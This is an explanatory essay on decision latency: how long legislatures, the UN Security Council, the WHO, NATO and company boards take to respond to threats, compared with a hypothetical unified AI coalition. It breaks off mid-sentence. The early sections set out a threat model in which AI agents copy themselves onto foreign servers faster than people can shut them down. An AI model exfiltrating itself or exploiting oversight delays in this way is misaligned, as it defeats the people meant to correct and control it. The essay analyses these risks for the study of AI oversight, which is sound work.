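# How fast human institutions decide compared with a unified AI coalition

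## What is decision latency, and why does it matter against AI?

Decision latency is the time from the first available sign of a threat to the moment the response takes effect. Institutions such as legislatures, security councils, military alliances and company boards take anywhere from hours to years to recognise a danger, agree on a response and carry it out. This delay often does little harm, because threats such as a drought or a rival's rearmament also develop slowly. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry that it could do great harm if many AI systems acted together against human interests, perhaps agreeing on each move in minutes.

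Decision latency has four parts. Detection time lasts until somebody notices a warning sign, and acceptance time lasts from then until the people who have to act believe it. Decision time is spent choosing and authorising a response, and execution time is spent carrying it out. Detection alone can take days. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which studies how investigators could use public traces such as code repositories and developer forums to spot an AI system slipping out of control, puts the pace of such work at "hours, days, or weeks". Investigators then still have to convince the people who must act.

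A decision latency is dangerous when it is longer than the response window, the time people have before they can no longer reverse the other side's gains.

detection + acceptance + decision + execution > response window

A response that takes longer than the time available comes too late, however good it is. Speed relative to the opponent therefore matters more than absolute speed. A parliament that takes a month to decide is fast enough for a threat that needs a year to develop, but even an emergency committee that decides in a day is too slow if the threat needs only an hour. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which is about control over AI companies, applies the same idea to oversight: the power to intervene is worth having only if people can use it "while intervention can still change the outcome".

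Suppose AI agents at a company begin copying themselves onto servers abroad. For 72 hours after the first trace appears in the logs, a coordinated shutdown would still catch every copy, but after that there would be too many copies in too many places to catch them all.

| Part of latency | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An engineer notices odd traffic in the logs | 20 |
| Acceptance | Managers stop treating it as a billing fault | 16 |
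| Decision | The company and two governments agree on a joint shutdown | 30 |
| Execution | Technicians in three countries cut off the servers | 12 |

The total is 78 hours, six too many. If the managers had believed the engineer after 4 hours instead of 16, the shutdown would have happened at hour 66, in time. If the window were only 24 hours, faster decisions alone would not be enough, because the other three parts add up to 48 hours even with decision time at zero. If the agents needed 30 days, all 78 hours would be harmless, and the company could spend another week checking whether it had misread the logs.

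This arithmetic is slightly simplified. Technicians can prepare a shutdown while ministers are still arguing, and any work they finish before the decision reduces execution time. The window must also be measured from the same point as the latency, the first available sign, so an opponent that hides its early moves leaves a shorter window.

That spare week of checking is a form of deliberation, in which people entitled to change a decision examine options, evidence and objections before it is made. Deliberation takes place mostly within acceptance and decision time, so anyone trying to shorten latency will be tempted to cut it. Doing so would reduce the chance that somebody points out a false alarm.

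### Holding most of the resources

An optimist could answer that humans would start with nearly everything: the land, the factories, the computers, the armies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument more precise with the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that whatever strategy unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI could use an analogous one and gain about as much. "Stealing" is a term from game theory, and here it requires only that both sides can make the same kind of move. If the assumption holds, and unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control the other 99%, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence, in a flexible form they can use later, once they have worked out what they want.

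The mathematics behind this comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, every player picks an action and receives a non-negative share of a total of one. The game is symmetric if swapping the players swaps their shares. In a symmetric game with 100 players, suppose ten form a hostile coalition that picks its joint actions by some rule, possibly a random one. The other ninety can split into nine blocks of ten, each applying the same rule independently. By symmetry, each of the ten blocks then expects a tenth of the total, so the majority expects nine tenths. Taylor proves more generally that a majority can secure a share in proportion to its size if it can divide itself like this and knows the minority's rule.

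Taylor noted that the majority as a whole need not be better coordinated than the minority, since its blocks act independently. But each block must match the minority's coordination, and a block of humans that needs three weeks to agree does not match a block of AI systems that needs three minutes. In the theorem, all players submit their actions at once, so this difference in speed has no effect. Taylor also noted that copying another player's strategy may not work, because what counts as a good move depends on a player's position.

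In a contest with a deadline, the outcome depends on how much each side can commit in time. Suppose a unit of resources is equally effective on either side. If humans hold 99% of all resources but commit only 0.5% of their share before the deadline, they bring about 0.5% of the total, while the AI systems bring their full 1%. Humans would need to commit only slightly more than 1% of what they own to match the AI systems, so they would have to be very slow to lose the advantage of such a large lead.

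Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He put alignment first, since people who cannot build AI that serves them cannot use it to match anybody's strategy. Unity is further down the list. AI systems may have values that are easier to state formally, which would let them strike an explicit compromise and form one very efficient coalition, while humans fail to form the 99 coalitions they would need to compete. Slow collective decisions belong under unity, as a failure to coordinate in time. Christiano did not expect unity to be a big problem, because he thought that people who want flexible influence have decent ways of coordinating. He concluded that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to reason with. He added that a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. That is fair, but stopping a minority is also a collective decision, and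 it too has to take effect in time.

Some objections to the assumption would apply even if humans decided instantly. A contributor to the discussion thread *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* pointed out that a large war can destroy part of what the two sides are competing for, so their shares no longer add up to a fixed total. The more altruistic side also cannot copy a threat of mutual destruction.

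The problem is hardest when the opponent is a unified AI coalition, meaning many AI systems that share goals and follow a common plan without bargaining over it. This unity is an assumption. Systems that rival companies built for different customers may have no goals in common, in which case they would have to negotiate, and the coalition would also take time to decide. Only evidence about how groups of AI systems behave can show how far the assumption holds.

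### Wiener on slow controllers

The worry about speed is much older than today's AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people may be unable to correct a machine that is faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. They may understand what it was doing only long after it has finished, when criticism is of no use. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts. He was answering a popular belief that machines produce only what people have put into them, so people can step in and change their course at any time.

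Wiener then argues that people act through feedback, observing the result and correcting themselves, so the power to stop a machine is not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signal of his body's position. When a machine handles its data faster than people can match, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In terms of the four parts, an off switch shortens execution time but not detection time.

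Other examples in the article illustrate other parts of the sum. The sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom was flooding the house, might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, a delay in finding a response. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines must keep pace with their performance. Where a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people need to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

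Four months later, also in *Science*, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel denied that a machine has a will. He wrote that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer or follow from them (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Even if Samuel was right, the timing argument still holds, because the bottle factory does exactly what its programmer intended.

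*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI, and lists a controller that is too slow as one way to lose control. It adds that a controller that cannot react in time has to act on predictions, which may be poor when the AI system is fast and complex.

Wiener offered no measurements, and most of his examples involve one person and one machine that isn't working against anyone. The problem is worse for institutions facing a hostile coalition, because institutions are usually slower than a single operator and an adversary could deliberately exploit the delay.

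### When technology speeds up and people do not

Decision latency can be a problem even without an adversary. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had fallen within ten years. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later judged that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a far riskier course.

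MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the acceleration would be asymmetric. Technology can speed up a great deal, but human thought, learning and conversation cannot, and many institutions run on fixed schedules such as terms of office. If everything sped up tenfold, including how fast diplomats think, events would take the same course in less time and decision latency would not matter. They compare the asymmetric case to a world where technology keeps its historical pace but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day. Response windows shrink while latency stays the same. The company with the runaway agents was safe when it had 30 days to respond, but at ten times the pace it has 72 hours and responds six hours too late.

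The argument assumes that AI will deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this would take roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort over the ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which is still well below the ten-million-fold rise in their conservative scenario. That scenario starts only once AI systems collectively match human researchers. They grant that progress could stall before then, but consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

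They also assume that human brains and institutional schedules will keep limiting good decisions, even when leaders have superintelligent advisers. Leaders could avoid this limit by handing decisions to those advisers, but then they would no longer be making the decisions.

The 31-hour figure also depends on the assumption that political crises speed up in step with technology, which is the weakest assumption behind it. Ships, envoys and cabinet meetings set much of the pace in October 1962, and faster research does not make a ship reach Cuba sooner. The figure therefore illustrates the ratio better than it forecasts crises in general. It comes closest to a forecast when software carries out the actions, as in a cyberattack.

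Acceleration would also bring the challenges closer together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the condition as τ_AI < τ_response, meaning that the time between deployments of consequential changes in AI capability is shorter than the time people need to assess each change and respond adequately. An institution in that position may still be working on one change when the next arrives. According to the paper, the inequality does not prove that control is falling further behind, because that also depends on the size of each change, the existing safety margins and the quality of improvements in control.

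Instead of speeding up institutions, people could try to lengthen the window they have to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss mandatory testing before deployment, and a leading power using a secure lead to slow down during the most dangerous period. But they doubt that testing rules would work without international agreement, and they say new treaties can take years to negotiate. Governments that want a longer window would have to start working on it well before the first sign of a threat.

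## How long do institutions take to decide in a crisis?

Institutions have responded to some crises within a day and to others only after decades. Part of this range comes from measuring between different events, so a timing means little unless its start and end events are stated. For example, when people say that a parliament acted within a week, they usually count from the introduction of a bill to its final vote. This includes only decision time and leaves out detection, acceptance and execution.

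### Legislatures

The US Congress acted quickly on the bank rescue of 2008, which went from proposal to law in 13 days. The Treasury sent Congress its proposal on 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. It wanted authority to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets that banks could no longer sell. The House of Representatives rejected the plan by 228 to 205 on 29 September. The Senate passed its own version by 74 to 25 two days later (Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*), and the House then accepted that version by 263 to 171. The president signed it on 3 October, four days after the House had rejected the first plan (The White House, *President Bush Signs H.R. 1424 Into Law*, 2008).

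During those four days, the Senate kept the rescue provisions that the House had rejected, as ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008) reported, and added a higher limit on deposit insurance and a long list of tax breaks. ProPublica's *H.R.1424*, a list of the bill's steps through Congress, shows that the House gave this version 90 minutes of debate. The rule for the debate allowed no amendments, so members could only accept or reject the bill as it stood.

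The same list shows how much the wrong start event can distort the count. Representative Patrick Kennedy introduced H.R. 1424 on 9 March 2007 as a bill on mental-health insurance, and the Senate later put the bank rescue into it. The decision on the rescue took 13 days, but counting from the bill's introduction to its signature gives 574.

Spending the money took longer than passing the law. The Treasury dropped its plan to buy troubled assets first and bought shares in the banks instead, making the first purchases on 28 October, 25 days after the signature and 43 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Counting from the bankruptcy understates the delay, because signs of trouble had appeared much earlier. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas had stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage investments. Measured from then, the delay was more than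 fourteen months.

The pandemic laws of 2020 passed even faster. Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, on 19 March. After two failed procedural votes, the Senate passed it unanimously on 25 March, and the president signed it on 27 March, eight days after its introduction. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill, which ran to more than 300 pages, on 19 March too, and it became law six days later. But both governments introduced their bills seven weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January, so the British law took 55 days from that declaration. Legislatures can act even faster when they only have to reject a measure. In December 2024, South Korea's parliament took about two and a half hours to vote down a declaration of martial law.

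Ordinary laws take much longer. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 US federal documents on AI and noted that several enacted ones had taken over a year from proposal to enactment. Part of an act against human trafficking took 435 days, a training programme on AI for government buyers took 445, and a flood research fellowship, with AI among its possible topics, took 664. Hung and colleagues chose these as examples of delay and give no average. Nobody treated the fellowship as an emergency, so its 664 days show how long a minor provision can wait, but are little guide to how fast Congress could act if it had to.

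The European Union's AI Act is a better test, since legislators were trying to get ahead of a fast-moving technology. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply later. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period. The original design sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) describes how foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, did not fit into that design. Legislators had to add a clause for them midway. Although the process took three years, one expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on European AI policy, remarked that many people saw the Act as rushed and too early.

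According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while lawmakers are still at work. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it is answering, which a training threshold does not capture.

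Even reporting on AI has become hard to do on a yearly schedule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that autumn. Four leading laboratories then released major models within 25 days of each other. Hung and colleagues similarly compare their 664 days with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. These comparisons do not measure crisis response, because a new model does not by itself call for a new law.

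 They show how quickly a rule can go out of date.

### The UN Security Council

International bodies add another layer of negotiation. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), multilateral rule-making takes years, while AI changes monthly or even weekly. The best measurements for crises are of the UN Security Council, which has fifteen members, including five permanent members who can veto its resolutions. Before the Council can pass a resolution on a war, it has to put the war on its agenda by holding a formal meeting about it.

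In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) measured how long civil conflicts wait for the Council's first formal meeting on them. They took 276 episodes of fighting since 1990 from a database of armed conflicts and measured the wait from when each episode became active, which requires at least 25 deaths a year.

Most episodes never got a meeting. Some died down first, and others were still under way on 1 January 2017, when Binder and Golub stopped counting. Leaving these out would make the Council look much quicker than it is, so they used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. It counts each episode without a meeting as a wait of at least the number of days observed.

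Suppose there are five conflicts. The Council meets on one of them on day 10 and on another on day 20. A third dies down on day 100 without a meeting, and the last two are continuing on day 1,000, also without one. The average wait for the two conflicts that got a meeting is 15 days. Survival analysis calculates, for each day, what share of the conflicts still waiting got a meeting. That share is one in five on day 10 and one in four on day 20, which leaves 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% still waiting. The figure stays at 60% up to day 1,000 because no other conflict gets a meeting.

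The daily rate at which waiting conflicts reach the agenda is called the hazard. To find out what raises or lowers it, Binder and Golub fitted Cox models, which have the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard on day t, x is a feature of the conflict, and β measures how much that feature changes the hazard. The baseline may rise and fall in any pattern. When the feature is being in a country that borders a permanent member, β is about −1.62. Since e^(−1.62) is about 0.2, such a conflict has about a fifth of the hazard of an otherwise similar one.

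The Council met on Libya six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict, but it took up the war between northern and southern Sudan in 2003, about twenty years after that war escalated. The average wait was just over three years, and just under 30% of episodes ever reached the agenda. The true average is longer, because Binder and Golub counted conflicts still waiting in 2017 as if they had reached the agenda then. They also counted wars already under way on 1 January 1990 from that date, so the average leaves out Sudan's years of war in the 1980s.

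| Feature of the conflict | Change in the hazard |
|---|---|
| Permanent members send more arms to the country (by one standard deviation) | −89% |
| A permanent member borders the country | −80% |
| At least two permanent members are its allies | about −70% |
| An elected member borders the country | −40% |
| Elected members' general views lie further apart (by one standard deviation) | −35% |
| 212 more civilian deaths in a year (one standard deviation) | +67% |
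| At least four elected members are its allies | +214% |

How quickly the UN Security Council took up a conflict depended more on its members' own interests than on the suffering the conflict caused. Permanent members seem to keep the UN out of conflicts in which they have a stake. They do this without the veto, which doesn't apply to putting a conflict on the agenda because that takes only nine votes of any kind. Disagreement among members also slowed the Council. The effect mostly faded within weeks or months when the permanent members disagreed, but it lasted when the ten elected members did. These findings are statistical associations from several models, and the association for elected members that border the conflict was weaker in some checks.

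Procedure causes little of the delay, so speeding it up would not have helped Sudan much. The Council's president is supposed to call a meeting within fourteen days of a state's request. Most of a three-year wait is therefore time when nobody asked for a meeting, or when those who asked could not get nine votes.

The UN Security Council may still not act once a crisis is on its agenda. It imposed sanctions on Libya on 26 February 2011 and authorised force on 17 March, and the first air strikes followed two days later. But *The UN Security Council Through The Numbers* (Stojkovski, 2025) reports much longer delays from an International Peace Institute study of civil wars between 1989 and 2006. On average, the first resolution came six months after the start of a war in Europe, seven years in Africa, twelve in the Americas and fifteen in Asia. Many of those wars had begun during the Cold War,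 when the Council was nearly paralysed, and it reacted sooner to wars that began after 1989.

Stojkovski dates the first resolution on Sudan to 1996, while Binder and Golub say the war reached the Council's agenda seven years later. The dates probably differ because the 1996 resolutions dealt with the Council's demand that Sudan hand over suspects in an attempt to assassinate Egypt's president, rather than with the war.

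The Security Council has recently found it harder to agree. It adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council in 2025 and the Year Ahead* (2026). Only 61.4% of them were unanimous, compared with 83.9% between 2014 and 2023. Security Council Report's *Mapping the Gap* (2026) describes the opposite trend in the 1990s, when annual resolutions rose from 37 in 1990 to 65 in 1999 and unanimity also increased. These counts don't measure speed, since a Council that passes fewer resolutions may still pass each one promptly. But members took until 29 May 2025 to agree on who would chair the Council's committees that year, the longest such delay since records of these appointments began in 1979.

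### WHO emergency declarations

The WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest formal alert for most of the past two decades. The director-general decides after consulting a committee of outside experts, so no government has a veto. Even so, delays have ranged from days to almost a year.

The WHO declared an international emergency over H1N1 influenza on 25 April 2009, ten days after an American laboratory identified the new virus in a patient. It declared one over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, thirty days after it picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Its emergency committee had met a week earlier but could not agree. For the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the declaration came on 8 August 2014, 138 days after Guinea notified the WHO in March. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the government announced an Ebola outbreak on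 1 August 2018. The WHO declared an emergency 350 days later, on 17 July 2019, after the committee had advised against it three times.

In a 2018 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to H1N1, the West African Ebola epidemic and Zika, and concluded that slow mobilisation had caused more delay than poor surveillance. The three cases were consistent with the idea that the world responds sooner when a disease is new and when Americans catch it, but not with the idea that it responds sooner to more severe outbreaks. Three cases are too few to settle this, and Hoffman and Silverberg offered their explanations as hypotheses. Still, their result resembles Binder and Golub's, in that the seriousness of the threat explained less than one would hope.

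Work on an outbreak can begin long before an emergency is declared. During the Congolese outbreak, health workers were vaccinating people within about a week of the announcement, nearly a year before the formal emergency. The declaration mainly serves to attract money and attention and to advise governments on travel and trade. The 350 days therefore measure how long the declaration took, and are a poor estimate of the delay in the whole response.

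### NATO

NATO showed the opposite pattern, declaring its position very quickly but acting more slowly. Article 5 of its treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. On the evening of 12 September 2001, a day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the allies stated that Article 5 would apply if the attacks turned out to have come from abroad. All nineteen members had to agree, so requiring unanimity does not always make a body slow.

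The condition in that statement took three weeks to meet. The United States presented its evidence to the allies, and NATO's secretary general confirmed on 2 October that Article 5 applied. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures of support. NATO surveillance aircraft began patrolling American airspace about four weeks after the attacks. The allies agreed so quickly on 12 September partly because Article 5 committed them to very little, since it lets each member take whatever action it thinks necessary.

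The sequence was shorter in September 2025. On the night of 9 to 10 September, around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, which any member can do when it feels threatened, and the allies held them the same day. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its eastern flank, with aircraft and a frigate among the first contributions. Some of the promised aircraft arrived over the following days, so the two days from incursion to announcement exclude some of the execution time.

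The fastest response came before any of these meetings. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of the drones that night under existing air-defence arrangements. Pilots and commanders still had to make decisions, but they did not need nineteen or thirty-two governments to agree first.

### Company boards

One might expect a company board to decide faster than any other institution, because it is small, can meet by video call and needs no public debate. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a little over four days passed between the dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and an agreement in principle for his return under a new board. The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023, nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, and the company announced the agreement late on the following Tuesday.

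This case shows that a fast decision is not necessarily a successful one. The directors told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only shortly before the announcement, and they did not prepare the staff. That kept the decision quick and secret, but the people whose cooperation they needed for it to last had not accepted the reasons for it. The measured time also leaves out whatever came earlier, because the public announcement is a poor indicator of when the directors first saw a problem.

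Systematic data on how quickly company boards decide are harder to find than famous stories, but legal deadlines give some idea of what regulators consider feasible. A listed American company has ten business days to state its position on a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy its shares directly from shareholders. It has four business days to disclose a serious cyberattack, and a carmaker has five to report a safety defect.

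The deadlines for reporting cyberattacks and defects start only when the company concludes that the attack is material or that the defect exists, so even a five-day limit does not shorten the time the company takes to detect the problem and accept that it is real. General Motors began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches in February 2014, more than a decade after its engineers first came across the problem.

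IBM's annual study of data breaches put the average time from intrusion to containment at about eight months in 2025, and companies were unaware of the breach for most of that time. The figure should be treated with some caution, because IBM sells security services and surveys only companies that eventually discovered a breach. It still suggests that a board would save little time by deciding within an hour if it learned of the intrusion six months late.

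### The timings side by side

| Institution and case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, bank rescue 2008 | Treasury sends proposal, 20 September | President signs, 3 October | 13 days |
| US Treasury, bank rescue 2008 | President signs, 3 October | First purchases of bank shares, 28 October | 25 days |
| US Congress, CARES Act 2020 | Bill introduced, 19 March | President signs, 27 March | 8 days |
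| UK Parliament, Coronavirus Act 2020 | Bill introduced, 19 March | Royal Assent, 25 March | 6 days |
| US Congress, three provisions touching on AI | Proposal | Enactment | 435 to 664 days |
| European Union, AI Act | Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Security Council, Libya 2011 | Uprising becomes armed conflict | First formal meeting | 6 days |
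| Security Council, Sudan | War escalates, mid-1980s | War reaches agenda, 2003 | about 20 years |
| Security Council, civil conflicts since 1990 | Conflict becomes active | First formal meeting | just over 3 years on average; most never |
| Security Council, civil wars 1989–2006 | War begins | First resolution | 6 months (Europe) to 15 years (Asia) |
| WHO, H1N1 2009 | Laboratory identifies virus, 15 April | Emergency declared, 25 April | 10 days |
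| WHO, COVID-19 | WHO picks up reports, 31 December 2019 | Emergency declared, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| WHO, Ebola in West Africa 2014 | Guinea notifies WHO, 23 March | Emergency declared, 8 August | 138 days |
| WHO, Ebola in DR Congo | Outbreak announced, 1 August 2018 | Emergency declared, 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| NATO, Article 5 in 2001 | Attacks, 11 September | Conditional declaration, 12 September | 1 day |
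| NATO, Article 5 in 2001 | Attacks, 11 September | Surveillance aircraft on patrol | about 4 weeks |
| NATO, drones over Poland 2025 | Incursion, 10 September | Consultations, 10 September | same day |
| NATO, drones over Poland 2025 | Incursion, 10 September | New operation announced, 12 September | 2 days |
| OpenAI board 2023 | Dismissal announced, 17 November | Agreement on return, 21 November | 4 days |

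If these institutions had faced the runaway AI agents, they would have needed a coordinated shutdown to take effect within 72 hours. Only NATO's declaration, consultations and announcement were that fast, and none of them was a completed response. Every law in the table would have come too late, even counting only from the day somebody had a text ready. With 30 days, the emergency laws and the OpenAI board would have been in time, provided that people detected and accepted the threat quickly and could carry out the decision in the days that remained.

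### The cases in which nobody acted

Most of these cases are well known because somebody eventually acted. Historians can date the signing of the bank rescue, but when a committee ignores a warning until everyone forgets it, there is no decision to date and the episode seldom gets a name. An average over famous cases therefore shows how long institutions take when they act, but not how often they fail to act.

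Stojkovski criticizes research on the Security Council because almost all its statistics cover only situations in which the Council did something. The Council passed no resolution on 17 of the 44 civil wars between 1989 and 2006. It also passed none on ten of the 25 deadliest conflicts between 1989 and 2012, so not all the missing cases were minor. The seven-year average for Africa leaves out every African war on which the Council stayed silent. Figures on legislation have the same gap, since a bill that dies in committee has no time from proposal to enactment.

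Choosing cases by how bad they became creates a subtler version of the problem. Binder and Golub criticise an earlier study for including only conflicts that reached 1,000 deaths in a single year. This selection relies on hindsight, because nobody knows which small wars will grow that large when the Council has to decide whether to meet. When Binder and Golub repeated their own analysis with only the larger wars, most of their results held or became stronger, which suggests that this bias does not explain those results.

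Counting every case without a response as a failure would be the opposite mistake. Some conflicts end without outside help, and some alarms are false. An institution that investigates a false alarm and does nothing has decided well. Researchers therefore need a list of real threats compiled without regard to who responded. Binder and Golub got theirs from the conflict database.

Famous crises were also unusually hard to miss. Everybody could see the attacks of 11 September, and by late September 2008 few members of Congress doubted that banks were in trouble, whatever they thought of the rescue. When a shock is that obvious, people need very little time to detect the problem and accept that it is real before they decide what to do. A coalition of AI systems that wanted to gain power unnoticed would have every reason to avoid causing such a shock, so the six-day and eight-day laws are closer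 to a best case than to a forecast. The record of AI companies' responses to the incidents of 2026 is open to the same doubt, because the public can only time responses to incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

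## Why do groups decide slowly, and what does the time buy?

A person acting alone can decide as soon as she has made up her mind, but the members of a group must also agree with one another, which can take far longer. Some of that extra time protects people from bad decisions and some is wasted, so anyone who wants to speed up group decisions needs to know which is which.

### The price of consent

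In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two kinds of costs. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions that others make against his interests. They fall as more members have to agree, and they are zero under unanimity, because he can block anything that would harm him. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more members have to agree. The best rule for a member is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

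Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. When a majority is enough and one member asks too much for his vote, the others can turn to somebody else. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each member has a reason to be stubborn. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a group of any size the cost of bargaining might then approach infinity, counting the good agreements the group never reaches. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they point out that whatever one member gains by bargaining, the others lose, so in hindsight all of them would have been better off if they could have agreed without it.

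Suppose a council has ten members, and k of them must agree before it acts. Let the expected harm to those outvoted be (10 − k)² and the harm from time spent deciding be k². The total is lowest at k = 5. If an emergency makes each hour of talking four times as harmful, the best k falls to 2. If instead the proposed action could do four times as much harm to those outvoted, the best k rises to 8. If both happen, it is 5 again. An emergency alone therefore does not justify reducing the number who must agree, because emergency measures are often more dangerous than ordinary ones.

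If all that mattered were the time and effort of reaching a decision, the best rule would be dictatorship. Buchanan and Tullock saw this as the element of truth in the belief that dictatorships are efficient. They also argued that if the common good were easy to identify and everybody pursued it, people would have little reason to put up with slow democratic procedures. A unified AI coalition largely meets this condition because, by definition, its members share goals. The people trying to stop it may share only that aim, and still disagree about whose data centres to switch off.

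### Waiting for the last member

Unanimity is slow even when nobody bargains. Suppose n members each need some time to become ready to agree, independently of one another, and the time is exponentially distributed with an average of m days. While j members are still undecided, the next one becomes ready after m/j days on average. Adding up these waits gives the expected time until k members are ready:

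m/n + m/(n − 1) + … + m/(n − k + 1) = m(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ)

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H₀ = 0. For 32 members, as many as NATO has, and an average of five days each, the waits are:

| Members who must be ready | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 hours |
| 17 (a majority) | 3.7 days |
| 22 (two thirds) | 5.6 days |
| 31 (all but one) | 15.3 days |
| 32 (all) | 20.3 days |

Waiting for the last member takes five of the twenty days. The size of the group matters much less than the share that must agree. With 64 members, a majority would still take about 3.6 days, and unanimity would take 23.7.

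The assumption that members become ready independently often fails, because they wait for the same evidence or react to the same shock. If they all became ready at the same moment, unanimity and a majority would each take five days on average. NATO's nineteen members agreed on their conditional declaration within a day of the September 11 attacks in 2001. If they had decided independently, each would have had to be ready in about seven hours on average for the expected time to unanimity to be one day. It is more likely that the attacks persuaded most of them at once.

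Members also copy one another, which speeds up agreement, and hold out for concessions, which slows it down. The formula assumes that everyone will eventually agree. If one member never will, the expected wait for unanimity is infinite.

### Veto players

A member may refuse a change because she prefers things as they are. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for people or bodies whose agreement is required for a decision. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argued that policy change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. It also becomes harder when a collective player, such as a parliamentary chamber, is more united, because a divided chamber offers more possible majorities for a change.

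George Tsebelis measured the room for change by the winset, the set of proposals that could defeat the status quo. In a simple example, policy runs on a scale from −10 to 10, the status quo is 0, and each veto player prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal. A player whose ideal is 4 will accept anything between 0 and 8. A second player with an ideal of 1 accepts only 0 to 2, so the winset shrinks to that range. A third with an ideal of 3 accepts 0 to 6, which leaves the winset unchanged, but after a fourth joins with an ideal of −1, there is no proposal that all of them prefer to the status quo. Adding veto players cannot enlarge the winset, but how much it shrinks depends on their ideals.

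Tsebelis noted that failing to decide sometimes leads to something worse than the previous status quo. Suppose a crisis in the example means that doing nothing leads to −6 instead of 0. The player at −1 now accepts anything between −6 and 4, and so do all the others. This may be why the United States passed its pandemic law in eight days and Britain in six, even though the US president and both chambers must agree, while a British government with a majority is normally the only veto player. But players accept this wider range only if they believe that doing nothing leads to −6. One who thinks it still leads to 0 will keep blocking, so being slow to accept that there is a crisis can look like stubbornness.

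The theory is about whether change is possible, and only indirectly about how long it takes. It is also hard to apply precisely. Binder and Golub could not calculate a winset for the Security Council because they did not know where each member stood on each conflict, so they used the spread of members' general views instead. Tsebelis took no side on whether faster is better. People who dislike the status quo want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it want the opposite.

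### Waiting for someone else to pay

Groups can also delay a change that all their members want. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1989, final version 1991), Alesina and Drazen studied countries that let debt and inflation grow although everyone could see that taxes would have to rise. They described the delay as a war of attrition, a model biologists use for two animals fighting over a prize. Fighting wears down both animals, and the first to give up loses.

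In their model, two groups suffer from inflation until one concedes. The group that concedes pays a share α of the new taxes, which is more than half, and the other pays 1 − α. Each group knows how much inflation hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other. It holds out as long as
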